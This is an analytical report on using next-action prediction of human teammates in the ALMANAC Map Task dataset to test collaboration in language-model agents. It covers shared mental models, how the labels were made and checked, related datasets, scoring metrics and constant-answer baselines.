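# Predicting human teammates' next actions as a test of collaboration in language-model agents

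## What next-action prediction is and why it is used to test teamwork

Next-action prediction tests language models on teamwork. A model reads a record of a human team's work up to some moment, then predicts what one member did next. Researchers apply the test to language-model agents, which are language models that act repeatedly in some environment by sending messages, using tools or moving objects. Such agents increasingly work alongside people, and researchers hope that a model that can predict a teammate's next action has some grasp of what the teammate knows and wants.

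In the Map Task, an exercise from social science, one person, the Guide, sees a route on a map, and another, the Follower, has to draw that route on a map that lacks it. The two communicate only by typing. In an invented example that uses the Follower's possible actions from a real dataset, the Follower's line has reached a pyramid, and the Guide writes that the route now turns left, just before the suspension bridge. If the bridge is where the message implies, the Follower will probably draw the turn. But one landmark on the Follower's map is out of place, and if that landmark is the bridge, the instruction makes no sense and the Follower is more likely to ask a question. The Follower might also realize from the message that the line went round the wrong side of the pyramid, and erase the last stretch. The model is given the messages, the drawing so far and the Follower's map, all as text,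 and must predict a single next action.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, put questions of this kind to six language models, using a dataset of human pairs doing the Map Task. They instruct the model to reproduce what a particular person would most likely do, rather than solve the task perfectly, and add that people can be incomplete, cautious or redundant. If the Follower made a mistake, the model therefore has to predict that mistake to be correct.

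### Terms from research on human teams

Most of the vocabulary in this field is older than language models. Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. Three workers who need the same machine have a dependency, which they can manage by order of arrival, fixed time slots, a manager's decision or bidding. In the Map Task, the main dependency is sequential. The Follower cannot draw a stretch of the route until the Guide has described it, and the Guide needs some idea of where that stretch ended to describe the next one usefully.

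Malone and Crowston treat collaboration, along with cooperation and competition, as one form of coordination, and note that the word often suggests peers working together on an intellectual task. For the tests in this report, collaboration means that people or agents with a common goal, and usually with different roles or knowledge, adjust to each other as they work.

Adjusting to a teammate requires some mental model of them. In their 2022 review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues describe a mental model as a knowledge structure that a person uses to describe, explain and predict some part of the world. A partner model is a mental model of a teammate's knowledge, intentions and likely actions. In a 1993 chapter on expert teams, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that each member has up to four mental models, covering the task, the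 equipment, the teammates and the team's ways of interacting. Later authors often reduce these to a task model and a team model.

A team has a shared mental model when its members' models are alike. Two of the 1993 authors later explained why this similarity should help. *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, by Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, argues that common knowledge lets members form accurate expectations of one another, which let them coordinate without much open discussion. Its example is a fighter pilot and the flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot doesn't need to know how the radar works in detail, but should know when the scope lacks a crucial piece of flight information, in order to supply it.

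Teammates can share a model that is wrong. Agreement is enough for a convention such as passing on the right in corridors, because passing on the left would work as well if everyone did it. But a route on a map has a right answer, so a Guide and a Follower who both believe that the line runs west of the pyramid will fail if it runs east. Researchers on human teams therefore often measure accuracy as well as similarity, though some leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared model.

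Andrews and colleagues also distinguish a lasting model from its state at a given moment, though many studies blur the two. For example, a model may include the knowledge that a partner tends to say "yes" before understanding, and this helps produce a state, such as the belief that the partner is lost right now. Next-action prediction mostly concerns states because a prediction has to fit a particular moment, but a good guess about the state may draw on how the partner has behaved so far.

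Grounding is the work by which people in conversation establish, confirm and repair their shared understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate it with a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first uttered it. A contribution to conversation has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. People stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, rather than aiming for perfect understanding, which is unattainable.

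Listeners give evidence that they understand by nodding, saying "uh huh", and showing through their gaze that they are still paying attention. Their next turn is also evidence, because whether they answer a question appropriately shows whether they understood it. In the Map Task, partners can only type to each other and cannot see each other's faces, so most of this evidence has to come from the next message or, when the Guide can see the canvas, the next line drawn on it. Next actions are therefore worth studying for anyone who wants to know whether a pair understand each other.

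### Why finished tasks seemed too little

Most benchmarks for agents count completed tasks. ToolBench and τ-Bench test whether an agent can complete tasks with software tools, WebArena tests whether it can complete them on websites, and MultiAgentBench tests whether several agents can complete a shared task, such as writing code. Chen and colleagues object that none of these shows whether an agent's behaviour supports a person who works with it. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) also object that evaluations typically start from a single instruction and end in a pass or a fail, without considering the quality of the result.

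In the Map Task, for example, it is hard to tell from the finished route what each member of the pair contributed. A well-drawn route may be due entirely to a patient Guide who caught each of the Follower's mistakes, and an excellent Follower may draw a poor route because the Guide gave careless directions.

Records of people working together looked like a remedy. Each session has only one result, but sessions in ALMANAC contain well over a hundred actions on average, and each action can serve as a test question. Questions from the same session resemble one another, though, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. The answers come from someone who took part in the session, so researchers don't have to decide what a good collaborator should have done. They also test every model on the same moments. Chen and colleagues add that an agent working through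 text is in much the same position as a remote colleague, without gesture or tone of voice, so decades of research on remote teamwork might apply to it. They leave open whether the established principles hold when the partner is a language model.

Earlier datasets of human collaboration, several of which covered negotiations, recorded what people said and how things ended, but not what people were thinking. In ALMANAC, participants labeled each action with their own report of the team's goal, their partner's understanding and their reason for acting. These mental-state labels can also be used to train models. This is one form of process-level supervision, which means training a model on the steps or reasoning of a task as well as its result.

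### Recorded histories and live partners

In a recorded-history test, the model answers questions about a fixed human record, and its answers don't change that record. Engineers would call this an open-loop test. Suppose the model predicts that the Follower will draw the turn, but the real Follower typed a question about the bridge. The scorer marks the prediction wrong, and the next item shows the true history, including the question and the Guide's reply, so the model never has to continue from its mistake.

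In a live test, the agent acts in a shared workspace, its partner reacts, and the agent has to carry on from there. A mistake stays in the workspace until somebody notices it, and a good question may prevent ten minutes of confusion. *Collaborative Gym* is a framework for live tests in which an agent and a user plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. Either side may act or send a message without waiting for the other. The user can be a real person or a language model that plays one and holds information the agent lacks. Shao and colleagues score whether the pair deliver a result and how good it is. They also examine how evenly the two sides share the initiative and how satisfied the human user is at the end.

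Live tests either take up people's time, which makes them expensive, or depend on a simulated user who may not behave as people do, and no two sessions run alike. Recorded-history tests are cheap and give every model the same questions. However, the people in the record were responding to other people and might treat a machine differently, and more data of the same kind would not remove this limitation.

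### From a correct answer to a good partner

Reading a good prediction score as a sign of collaborative ability means accepting a chain of inference with three links:

1. The model predicts what this person does next.
2. It does so because it represents the person's state, meaning what the person knows, intends and has misunderstood.
3. A model that represents the person's state could work well with that person.

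A program can score well on next-action prediction without using any information about the person. The Guide in ALMANAC can only send messages, so a program that always answers "message" gets the Guide's type of action right every time. The Follower has five types of action, but a constant answer will still score well if one type is common enough.

Even real predictive skill may not come from a model of the partner. The best reason to expect that it does is Clark and Brennan's point that what people do next shows how they understood what came before. But although a question about the bridge shows the Follower's confusion to anyone who reads it, a model could predict the question without representing that confusion. It may have learned that people often ask something after a long instruction. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of embodied agents that work in pairs, raises another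 possibility, which it calls self-projection. Once two agents hold the same beliefs about the objects around them, one can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. This shortcut fails when the partner believes something different, which is when a partner model matters most. Conversely, a model might represent the Follower's doubt correctly and still guess "question" when this Follower chose to draw a tentative line and see what happened.

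The evidence that representing a partner helps in working well with them comes from human teams. Stout and colleagues cite a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in which raters judged crews more effective when their members knew more about each other's duties. Andrews and colleagues cite a field study of 71 military combat teams in which teams with more similar mental models performed better, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) conducted a meta-analysis of research of this sort. These findings are about people, who usually act on what they know. A language model might correctly predict that the Follower is about to go round the wrong side of the pyramid but, when acting as the Guide, send the next instruction without correcting the mistake.

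How much teammates need to anticipate one another also depends on the setting. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus place medical and military teams, which must anticipate one another under time pressure, at one end of a spectrum, and software design and consulting teams at the other. The theory of shared mental models applies most clearly when teammates have no time to talk. ALMANAC's pairs had no time limit and could type as much as they liked, so a Follower who failed to anticipate the Guide could ask.

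Chen and colleagues describe next-action prediction only as a diagnostic for whether models can simulate the observable layer of collaboration, not as the end goal. They also have models predict the mental-state labels, to help distinguish understanding from fitting surface patterns.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. It is in question whenever nobody can observe the ability directly, as with partner models. According to Andrews and colleagues, researchers can only infer a mental model, either from behaviour, which fatigue and stress also affect, or from introspection, which is not fully reliable. Next-action prediction relies on behaviour, while mental-state labels rely on introspection.

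One kind of evidence for the construct validity of a prediction test is agreement with other measures of the same ability. If next-action prediction measures how well a model understands a partner, then models that do well on it should also do well at, say, noticing when a partner has misunderstood an instruction. Another kind is independence from general capability. Stronger language models do better at most things, so a test on which they also do better may only be measuring general capability. Some correlation is expected, since understanding a partner presumably takes general ability too, but the score should still separate models that are otherwise about equally capable.

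The remaining kind of evidence is whether prediction scores predict live team results. Agents with higher scores should achieve more, or cause less trouble, when they work with actual partners. This evidence bears most directly on whether the scores reflect teamwork, but it is the hardest to collect because the same models have to take both the recorded-history test and the live one. There also have to be enough models, with scores far enough apart, to detect a relation.

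## How human teamwork is recorded and labelled

A next-action test takes its questions and answers from a record of people at work, so the test depends on how researchers made that record. ALMANAC's record comes from a new version of the Map Task. In *The HCRC map task corpus* (1991), Anderson and colleagues credit the original task to a 1983 work by Brown, Anderson, Yule and Shillcock.

### The original Map Task

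Researchers who study conversation can easily control scripted speech, but it is unlike real talk. Recordings of everyday life may contain few examples of what the researchers want to study, and they often don't know what the speakers knew. HCRC, the research centre that created the 1991 corpus, designed it as a compromise in which the speakers talk freely but the researchers decide what each of them can see.

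The Guide and the Follower sit facing each other across a desk, each with a map the other can't see. Both maps mark the start, but only the Guide's marks the route and the finish. The researchers tell the pair that the maps differ and leave them to find out how. The start and the finish are each next to a landmark that appears on both maps. Between them, shared landmarks alternate with ones that differ, so a pair starts easily but soon runs into trouble.

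Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, sorted these differences. Of the 267 landmarks on the corpus's 16 pairs of maps, about half are identical on both maps and roughly a hundred appear on only one. Another twenty are ten landmarks counted twice because their names differ between the maps, such as "cliffs" on one and "sandstone cliffs" on the other. The remaining sixteen appear twice on the Guide's map and once on the Follower's, and they cause the most confusion.

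The speakers were 64 Glasgow undergraduates. Each took part in four conversations, one with a friend and one with a stranger in each role. This gave 128 dialogues. A barrier kept half of the speakers from seeing their partner's face. To score a pair, the researchers laid a one-centimetre grid over the maps and counted the squares between the Follower's route and the Guide's.

### ALMANAC's online version

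Chen and colleagues moved the task to a web platform on which partners type to each other. The change made the task harder and slower in pilot sessions with the original maps, so they cut the number of landmarks and simplified the route. The Follower's five types of action are sending a message, drawing with a brush, erasing, undoing the latest edit and resetting the whole canvas.

Chen and colleagues warn the language models about the misplaced landmark on the Follower's map, but don't mention it anywhere else. They say the participants were trained on the rules and the platform, so it is unclear whether the pairs were also warned. If not, the models start with information that the people they are imitating had to discover.

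The researchers also varied what the Guide could see. They randomly assigned 13 pairs to give the Guide a live view of the Follower's canvas, so the Guide could spot a wrong turn as the Follower drew it. In the 12 pairs assigned to have no live view, the Guide saw only the Guide's map and had to rely on what the Follower typed.

The 25 pairs produced 2,987 actions, about 120 per pair, and roughly three in five were messages. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 16 minutes, so some pairs took far longer than others. Average route accuracy was 0.66. Chen and colleagues define accuracy as the share of the Follower's drawn squares that overlap the true route, but the scoring rule they cite also gives partial credit for near misses. Both methods score only the squares the Follower drew, so a careful Follower who stopped halfway could score very well.

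Accuracy was similar whether the Guide could see the canvas (0.65) or not (0.67). Pairs without the live view took an average of 122 actions, compared with 117 for pairs with it. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra effort of working without the view. However, the standard deviations were above 80 actions in both conditions, and with so few pairs, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

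### What the participants reported

Participants reported their thoughts in two stages. When the drawing reached 25, 50 and 75% of the route, the platform interrupted them with questions about what the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and what they themselves had been doing since the last checkpoint. They answered aloud, usually in 10 to 20 seconds, and software transcribed the recordings.

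Right after the session, each participant reviewed their own actions one at a time. The screen showed the sequence of actions, a screenshot of the moment, and the participant's checkpoint answers closest in time. For each action, the participant first explained aloud why they had taken it, then answered multiple-choice questions. The table below gives the options for the three mental-state labels and how often participants chose each one in the 19 sessions that Chen and colleagues set aside for training models. Every question also had an "other" option.

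| Label | Answer | Average share of a session's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Team goal | Clear on what to do and working on it | 43.9% |
| | Working toward a shared understanding | 38.7% |
| | Something was unclear and we were working it out | 11.8% |
| | Still figuring out what we needed to do | 4.8% |
| Partner intent | Understood; on the same page | 57.9% |
| | Probably understood, but I was not sure | 19.5% |
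| | Waiting for more information | 16.1% |
| | Misunderstood; not aligned | 3.7% |
| | Gave no clear signal | 1.7% |
| Self-reasoning | Carrying out an agreed plan | 41.8% |
| | Confirming the situation with my partner | 27.9% |
| | Repairing a mistake or misunderstanding | 11.9% |
| | Sharing or requesting information to align | 10.4% |
| | Exploring on my own | 3.8% |
| | Waiting for more information | 2.1% |

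In a fourth question, participants said whether the two partners were on the same page. Those who answered no gave a reason, such as a different understanding of the current state, missing information or an unclear message.

The earlier invented message, that the route turns left just before the suspension bridge, shows how a single action might be labelled. The Follower's bridge is on the far side of the map, so she types, "is your bridge near the pyramid?" After the session, she sees a screenshot of that moment and explains, "My bridge was nowhere near the pyramid, so I wanted to check we meant the same thing." For the team goal, she chooses "something was unclear and we were working it out". The Guide had sounded confident, so for her partner she chooses "probably understood". Her own reason is harder to classify, because her question both confirms the situation and requests information.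 She chooses requesting information, and adds that the two were not on the same page because they understood the current state differently.

She asks the question because the bridge is in a different place on her map, a fact that appears only in her spoken rationale. None of the multiple-choice answers can express it. Chen and colleagues call one label "partner intent", but its options describe how well the partner understood, and the "team goal" options mostly describe how clear the pair were about what they were doing. The labels therefore track how well the pair were coordinating more than what each person believed about the map. A model could predict all three labels correctly without working out where the Follower thought the bridge was.

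### How far to trust the labels

Chen and colleagues checked whether participants' accounts of their thoughts matched what the participants had said during the task. The researchers could not have two people label the same thought and compare the results, because only the participant can say with authority what they were thinking. To compare the accounts with the earlier speech, they used SBERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts usually score near 0.

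In this check, Chen and colleagues compared each of 139 checkpoint answers with the rationales that the same person later gave for actions in that stretch of the task, and with other participants' rationales from the same point. The average similarity was 0.43 to the person's own rationales and 0.33 to other people's, a consistent difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The gap was almost the same in both canvas conditions.

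Participants' checkpoint answers matched their own rationales better than other people's, so the rationales contain something specific to the person who gave them, not just what anyone might say halfway through a Map Task.

The similarity does not establish that the rationales are accurate. Participants could see their nearest checkpoint answer on the screen as they spoke, and could repeat or paraphrase it. Even without the answer on screen, the similarity would be raised because people have favourite words and each pair has its own mishaps to talk about. Someone who gave a mistaken account of their reasons at the checkpoint and stuck to it afterwards would also score well. The comparison used only the spoken material, so it is at best indirect evidence for the multiple-choice labels that models have to predict.

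Chen and colleagues acknowledge two risks in asking people afterwards. One is recall bias, since memories fade or are altered by later events. The other is rationalisation, in which people give a sensible reason for something they did without much thought. The researchers respond that the checkpoints captured people's thoughts during the task, and that the checkpoint answers and screenshots helped participants recall particular moments. They suggest that future studies might have people think aloud as they work, or take physiological measurements.

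This reply is partly convincing, because someone looking at the actual canvas and message has much more to go on than someone asked for a general impression half an hour later. But each participant had to explain about sixty actions on average, with only three checkpoint answers to help. The checkpoint answer nearest to an action could also have been given after it. A Follower who realised at the halfway point that the bridge was misplaced might see her halfway answer beside an earlier action and report a doubt she did not yet have. Rationalisation is even harder to rule out, because a screenshot helps people invent a plausible reason as much as it helps them remember the real one.

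Researchers could find out how much of the match comes from the prompt on the screen by having half of the participants label their actions without seeing their checkpoint answers.

Chen and colleagues' paper also reports two different numbers of participants. The main text gives 50, which fits 25 pairs, but the appendix describes 66. The appendix's separate counts for gender, age and education each add up to 66, so that figure isn't a misprint. The other 16 people may have been in pilot sessions or in sessions the researchers later dropped, but the paper doesn't include an explanation. If the researchers did drop sessions, the reason matters, because leaving out pairs who got hopelessly lost would remove some of the most informative misunderstandings.

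Of those 66 people, 61 were under 35 and 60 had at least a bachelor's degree. Chen and colleagues used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, but don't report how many partners already knew each other. HCRC had varied this deliberately. Some participants were not native English speakers, and the analysis doesn't account for how well they spoke it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 25 sessions is a modest number and that a single controlled task may not represent longer or messier work. They counter that each of the 2,987 actions has its own detailed labels, which make the dataset richer but don't increase the number of people or pairs.

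### What observers can see that participants cannot

Even an honest and accurate label records only what a participant believed, and participants can be wrong about whether they understand each other. Li and colleagues studied this in the original corpus by using GPT-5, a language model, to label about 13,000 mentions of landmarks in the transcripts with the landmark the speaker meant and the one the listener thought was meant.

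In one dialogue, the Guide's map shows a "vast meadow" in two places and the Follower's shows only the upper one. The Guide mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The Follower asks, "a vast meadow?", and the Guide confirms it. They now have different meadows in mind. The Follower then describes where hers is, the Guide accepts this, and for a while both are talking about the upper one. Later the Guide mentions the lower meadow again, and the Follower cannot find it.

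If these two had labelled their actions as ALMANAC's participants did, both might well have reported being on the same page when they were not. A misplaced bridge could easily have the same effect, since each partner can find a bridge and has no reason to ask about it. In an average ALMANAC session, participants reported a misunderstanding on the partner question for fewer than 4% of actions, and that figure can include only misunderstandings that somebody noticed.

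Misunderstandings like the one about the meadow seem to be rare. Once Li and colleagues treated two names for the same landmark as agreement, listeners had the wrong landmark in mind for 1.8% of mentions. The rate was 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on the Guide's map. The 1.8% is a rough figure, though, because GPT-5 made at least one error on 5.6% of the 504 mentions that one of the researchers checked by hand. Many of those errors involved failing to notice that the listener had identified a landmark at all, rather than choosing the wrong one, but the overall error rate is still about three times the rate being measured.

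Observers can also miss misunderstandings because they see both maps. In one dialogue, the Guide mistook the finish for the start, and the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 missed the misunderstanding from the beginning. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call an omniscient bias, in which the model could see both maps and so treated the contradictions as noise instead of as evidence that the two people were starting from different places.

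ALMANAC also includes some observers' judgements. Three people labelled 180 of its actions by what each action contributed to grounding, for example acknowledging a message, repairing a misunderstanding or asking for a repair. Their agreement was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.5's agreement with the human labels was 0.76 on 172 of the 180 actions, and Chen and colleagues then had it label the remaining actions in the dataset.

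These judgements fit the participants' own reports. Participants were more likely to say that their partner understood when the action was an acknowledgement, and more likely to report a misunderstanding when it was a repair. This is modest support for the mental-state labels, because participants could see each action as they labelled it. They could have inferred a misunderstanding from a line like "no, the other side of the pyramid" without remembering what they thought at the time.

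### Negotiators and rescue teams

Chen and colleagues compare ALMANAC with three well-known sets of human conversations, none of which has mental-state labels. In MutualFriends, from 2017, two people exchange information to find a friend they have in common. The other two sets contain negotiations, in which the partners have to reach an agreement but want different things from it.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 short negotiations in which two people divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person sees only their own values for the items. At the end, both state separately what they think they agreed, and if their answers conflict, neither scores anything. This is a good test of shared understanding because conflicting answers reveal pairs who only appeared to agree, but it happens only once, after the conversation is over.

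*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) has more information about the people. It contains 1,030 negotiations between pairs of participants playing campsite neighbours who want extra food, water and firewood. Before each negotiation, the researchers randomly assigned each person an order of priorities and asked for reasons to support it, such as needing water for a long hike. They also gave participants personality questionnaires, and asked them afterwards how satisfied they were and how much they liked their opponent. So the researchers know what each person wanted throughout, but not what either thought the other wanted at any given moment.

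Three experts labelled the negotiating strategies in 396 of these conversations. They agreed closely on whether a speaker had appealed to someone else's needs (a reliability of 0.89 out of 1) but much less on whether a speaker had shown empathy (0.42), so Chawla and colleagues left empathy out of their analysis. The low agreement suggests that outsiders may struggle to judge attitudes from a few typed lines.

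In MindCraft, an earlier dataset, participants played the block-building game Minecraft and reported at intervals what they and their partner knew. ALMANAC differs by attaching such reports to every action.

Researchers can also learn what people believe by planting the belief, as they did in Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded to develop software that could assist human teams. DARPA's programme summary, *ASIST*, describes theory of mind as inferring people's mental states from their actions, then using those states to predict their future actions. Researchers at Arizona State University collected data from 1,160 Minecraft games for the programme, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). *The ToMCAT Dataset*, from one of the programme's projects,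 combines brain scans, eye tracking and heart rates from 40 three-person rescue teams. Chen and colleagues suggest using this sort of physiological evidence to check labels, though heart rate alone cannot show what somebody believes about a teammate.

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to next-action prediction. In it, 64 teams of three searched a damaged building for victims in two 15-minute missions. Players could act as a searcher, a medic or an engineer who cleared rubble, and the most badly hurt victims needed all three players at once. Each player's map showed one section of the building that all three could see and one that only that player could see.

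The players also carried numbered markers to leave as signals. For two members of each team, marker 1 meant "no victim" and marker 2 meant "ordinary victim". The researchers swapped these meanings for the third member. If a teammate left marker 1 outside an empty room, the third member would think there was a victim inside and might go in.

Six research groups built agents to follow the games, using methods such as Bayesian networks and neural networks rather than today's language models. At minutes 4, 9 and 14 of each mission, the agents had to forecast the team's final score and infer which map and marker meanings each player had. Whenever the player with the swapped meanings came across a teammate's marker, the agents also had to predict whether that player would enter the room. Freeman and colleagues tested the agents on 24 missions kept out of the training data.

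The agents beat guessing in nearly every case, but a few human observers who watched the games on video did better than the agents on all four measures. The gap was largest for marker meanings and room entry, the two measures that involve false beliefs. The observers could hear the players talk, while the agents worked from the game's data feed, so their results aren't fully comparable.

When researchers plant beliefs in players, they know the correct answer to every question about those beliefs without relying on anyone's memory. But players may not use the information they are given. The agents' guesses about the maps did not reliably improve during a mission, and Freeman and colleagues report that this was likely because many players ignored their maps. An agent could therefore be marked wrong for failing to detect knowledge that never affected the player's actions.

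The room-entry measure has a different weakness. Freeman and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with a coin flip between entering and not entering. If players nearly always entered, or nearly always stayed out, always predicting the more common choice would also beat the coin flip.

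## How predictions are scored and what the scores mean

Always predicting a message could also score well on ALMANAC, because most of the actions in it are messages. How good an accuracy of 0.56 is depends on what always giving the most common answer would have scored.

### The task as a formula

For each test question, Chen and colleagues give the model a profile of the participant, a map in the form of a grid of numbered squares, and the record of what the pair have done so far. If $p$ is the profile, $M$ the map and $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ the actions up to that moment, the prediction for action $t$ is

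$$\hat{a}_t = f(p, M, a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $f$ is the model together with its prompt, and the hat marks a prediction. The actions in the brackets have no hats because a recorded-history test always gives the model the actions people actually took.

A model that had to simulate a whole session would work from its own earlier predictions instead:

$$\hat{a}_t = f(p, M, \hat{a}_1, \hat{a}_2, \ldots, \hat{a}_{t-1})$$

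Predicting a sequence of actions is much harder than predicting only the next one. A model that predicts the type of action correctly 56% of the time would get ten types in a row right about three times in a thousand if its mistakes were independent. A simulated session that differs from the recorded one could still be realistic, though, since the same two people might have acted differently on another day.

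The profile contains the participant's gender, age group and education, and their answers to 14 questions about how they work in teams, such as how often they report progress to the others. Chen and colleagues tell the model to treat the profile as a soft tendency and to trust the history where the two conflict. They don't report scores for predictions made without the profile, so their results don't show whether it helps.

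Each question is about a moment when a particular person acted, and the prompt names that person's role, so the model never has to work out whose turn it is. The model also has no option to answer that the person will wait, although an unsure Follower may well wait to see whether the Guide adds anything.

### Types, words and lines

The simplest score is action-type accuracy, the share of questions where the model chose the correct one of the Follower's five action types.

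Recall is calculated separately for each action type. The recall for erasing, for example, is the share of real erasures that the model predicted as erasures. Chen and colleagues don't say how they combine the types, but pooling all the actions would make recall identical to accuracy, and the recall and accuracy they report differ. They must therefore have averaged over types in some way, presumably with equal weight for each. If so, always answering "message" gets a recall of 1 for messages and 0 for the other four types, which averages to 0.20.

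Weighting all action types equally gives rare actions a lot of influence. The three test sessions without a live view contain only three resets, one per session, yet resets make up a fifth of the recall score. Predicting one more reset correctly would add almost 0.07 to that score. The three test sessions with a live view contain no resets, so recall is averaged over the four types that occur, and a constant answer would get 0.25. The two conditions' recall scores therefore aren't comparable.

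For messages, the researchers compare the model's wording with what the person typed. They use SBERT to compare meanings, as they did with the participants' rationales, and ROUGE-L to measure how many words two texts share in the same order. Both can mislead on short messages. If the Follower typed "which side of the pyramid", the prediction "left side of the pyramid" would get 0.8 on ROUGE-L because four of the five words match, even though it turns a question into a statement. The prediction "do I go left or right of it" asks the same thing but would get only about 0.15. SBERT should handle the second prediction better, but it would probably still give the first a high score.

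SBERT scores also need their own baseline. Messages in a Map Task all concern the same few landmarks and directions, so even unrelated ones should be somewhat similar. The similarity of 0.33 between participants' checkpoint answers and other people's rationales is a rough guide, though typed messages are shorter than spoken explanations. The right baseline would be the similarity between each real message and one from a different pair at a similar stage, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

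The drawing score depends on distance from a target route. Each square that the model draws earns 1 if it lies on the route, 2/3 if it is one square away, 1/3 if it is two away, and 0 beyond that. A diagonal step counts as one square. The final score is the average over the squares drawn. Suppose the route runs straight along row 5 and the model draws five squares that drift away from it:

| Predicted square | Distance from route | Points |
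|---|---|---|
| Row 5, column 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 5, column 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 6, column 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Row 7, column 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Row 8, column 6 | 3 | 0 |

The points add up to 3, so the drawing scores 0.60. If the model had stopped after two squares, it would have scored 1.00.

Chen and colleagues score predicted drawings against a "ground-truth route", but they don't say explicitly whether this is the correct route or the line the Follower actually drew. The meaning of the score depends on which it is. The correct route is more likely, because that is what the phrase means when they score the human pairs' finished drawings. But their "ground-truth message" is the message the participant actually sent, so the "ground-truth route" could also be the line the Follower drew.

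If the target is the correct route, the score rewards solving the task. If the real Follower drew exactly the drifting line in the table, a model that predicted all five squares perfectly would get 0.60, while a model that ignored the person and drew straight along row 5 would get 1.00. This scoring contradicts the prompt, which asks for the Follower's likely mistakes. The human pairs' finished routes averaged 0.66, so a perfect imitator might score around 0.66, or somewhat less because people erase their worst lines before they finish. A model that scored far higher would be drawing better than the people it is meant to predict. Strong models can draw very well when the goal is to follow the correct route. In *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), language models played both roles, and pairs of GPT-5.5 agents reached a route accuracy of 0.98 in one condition.

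Comparing the predicted squares with the ones the Follower drew next, and taking points off for squares left out, would remove the ambiguity.

### What the prompted models scored

The table shows the Follower results for the four models that Chen and colleagues prompted without training them on ALMANAC or showing them the participants' mental-state labels. The first number in each cell is for sessions where the Guide could see the canvas live, and the second is for sessions where the Guide could not.

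| Model | Action type accuracy | Action type recall | Message similarity (SBERT) | Drawing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.43 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.45 |

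Every model has an accuracy and recall of 1.00 for Guides, because Guides can only send messages. The models only have to predict the wording of those messages, on which they score between 0.22 and 0.24 with the live view and between 0.28 and 0.33 without it.

GPT-5.5 is the best of the four at predicting what type of action the Follower takes and what the Follower types, but it doesn't have the highest drawing score in either condition. Llama has the lowest accuracy and the highest drawing score with the live view. This would be less surprising if the drawing score measures closeness to the correct route than if all the scores measured a single ability to predict the Follower.

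Chen and colleagues conclude that the models generally predict action types, messages and drawings better without the live view. They suggest that a Guide who can see the canvas corrects and interrupts more in response to it, and that these reactions are hard to predict from text. The accuracy and message scores fit this account, but three of the four models do better on drawings with the live view, Llama and GPT-5.5 by 0.12 each.

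With the standard prompt, the models predict an action and then give a brief rationale. In a variant, they write the rationale first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In sessions with the live view, this raised accuracy for all four models, by 2 points (GPT-5.5) to 9 points (Claude). Without the view, Llama's accuracy fell by 7 points and the others' changed by no more than 3. With so few test sessions, this pattern could easily change.

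### The score for always answering "message"

Chen and colleagues don't report a constant-answer baseline, which is the score obtained by always giving the most common answer. Most of what it requires is in their averages for the test sessions. Multiplied by three sessions, these give the following totals:

| Type of action | Live view | No live view |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 245 | 201 |
| Draw | 84 | 68 |
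| Erase | 29 | 74 |
| Undo | 36 | 11 |
| Reset | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 394 | 357 |

Only Followers draw, erase, undo and reset, so they took 149 non-message actions with the live view and 156 without it. But the table combines both roles' messages, and the baseline depends on how many of those messages Followers sent.

If Followers sent half of the messages, then with the live view they would have sent 122.5 messages out of 271.5 actions, and always answering "message" would score 0.45. Without the view, the same calculation gives 100.5 out of 256.5, or 0.39. The next table shows how much these estimates depend on the assumed share.

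| Followers' share of messages | Baseline, live view | Baseline, no live view |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 50% (assumed above) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With an even split, Claude, Qwen and Llama score within 0.02 of the constant answer when the Guide has a live view, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.11 above it. Without the view, every model beats the constant answer by between 0.12 and 0.20. GPT-5.5's lead is a fifth of what a perfect score would give when the Guide has the view, and a third when it doesn't.

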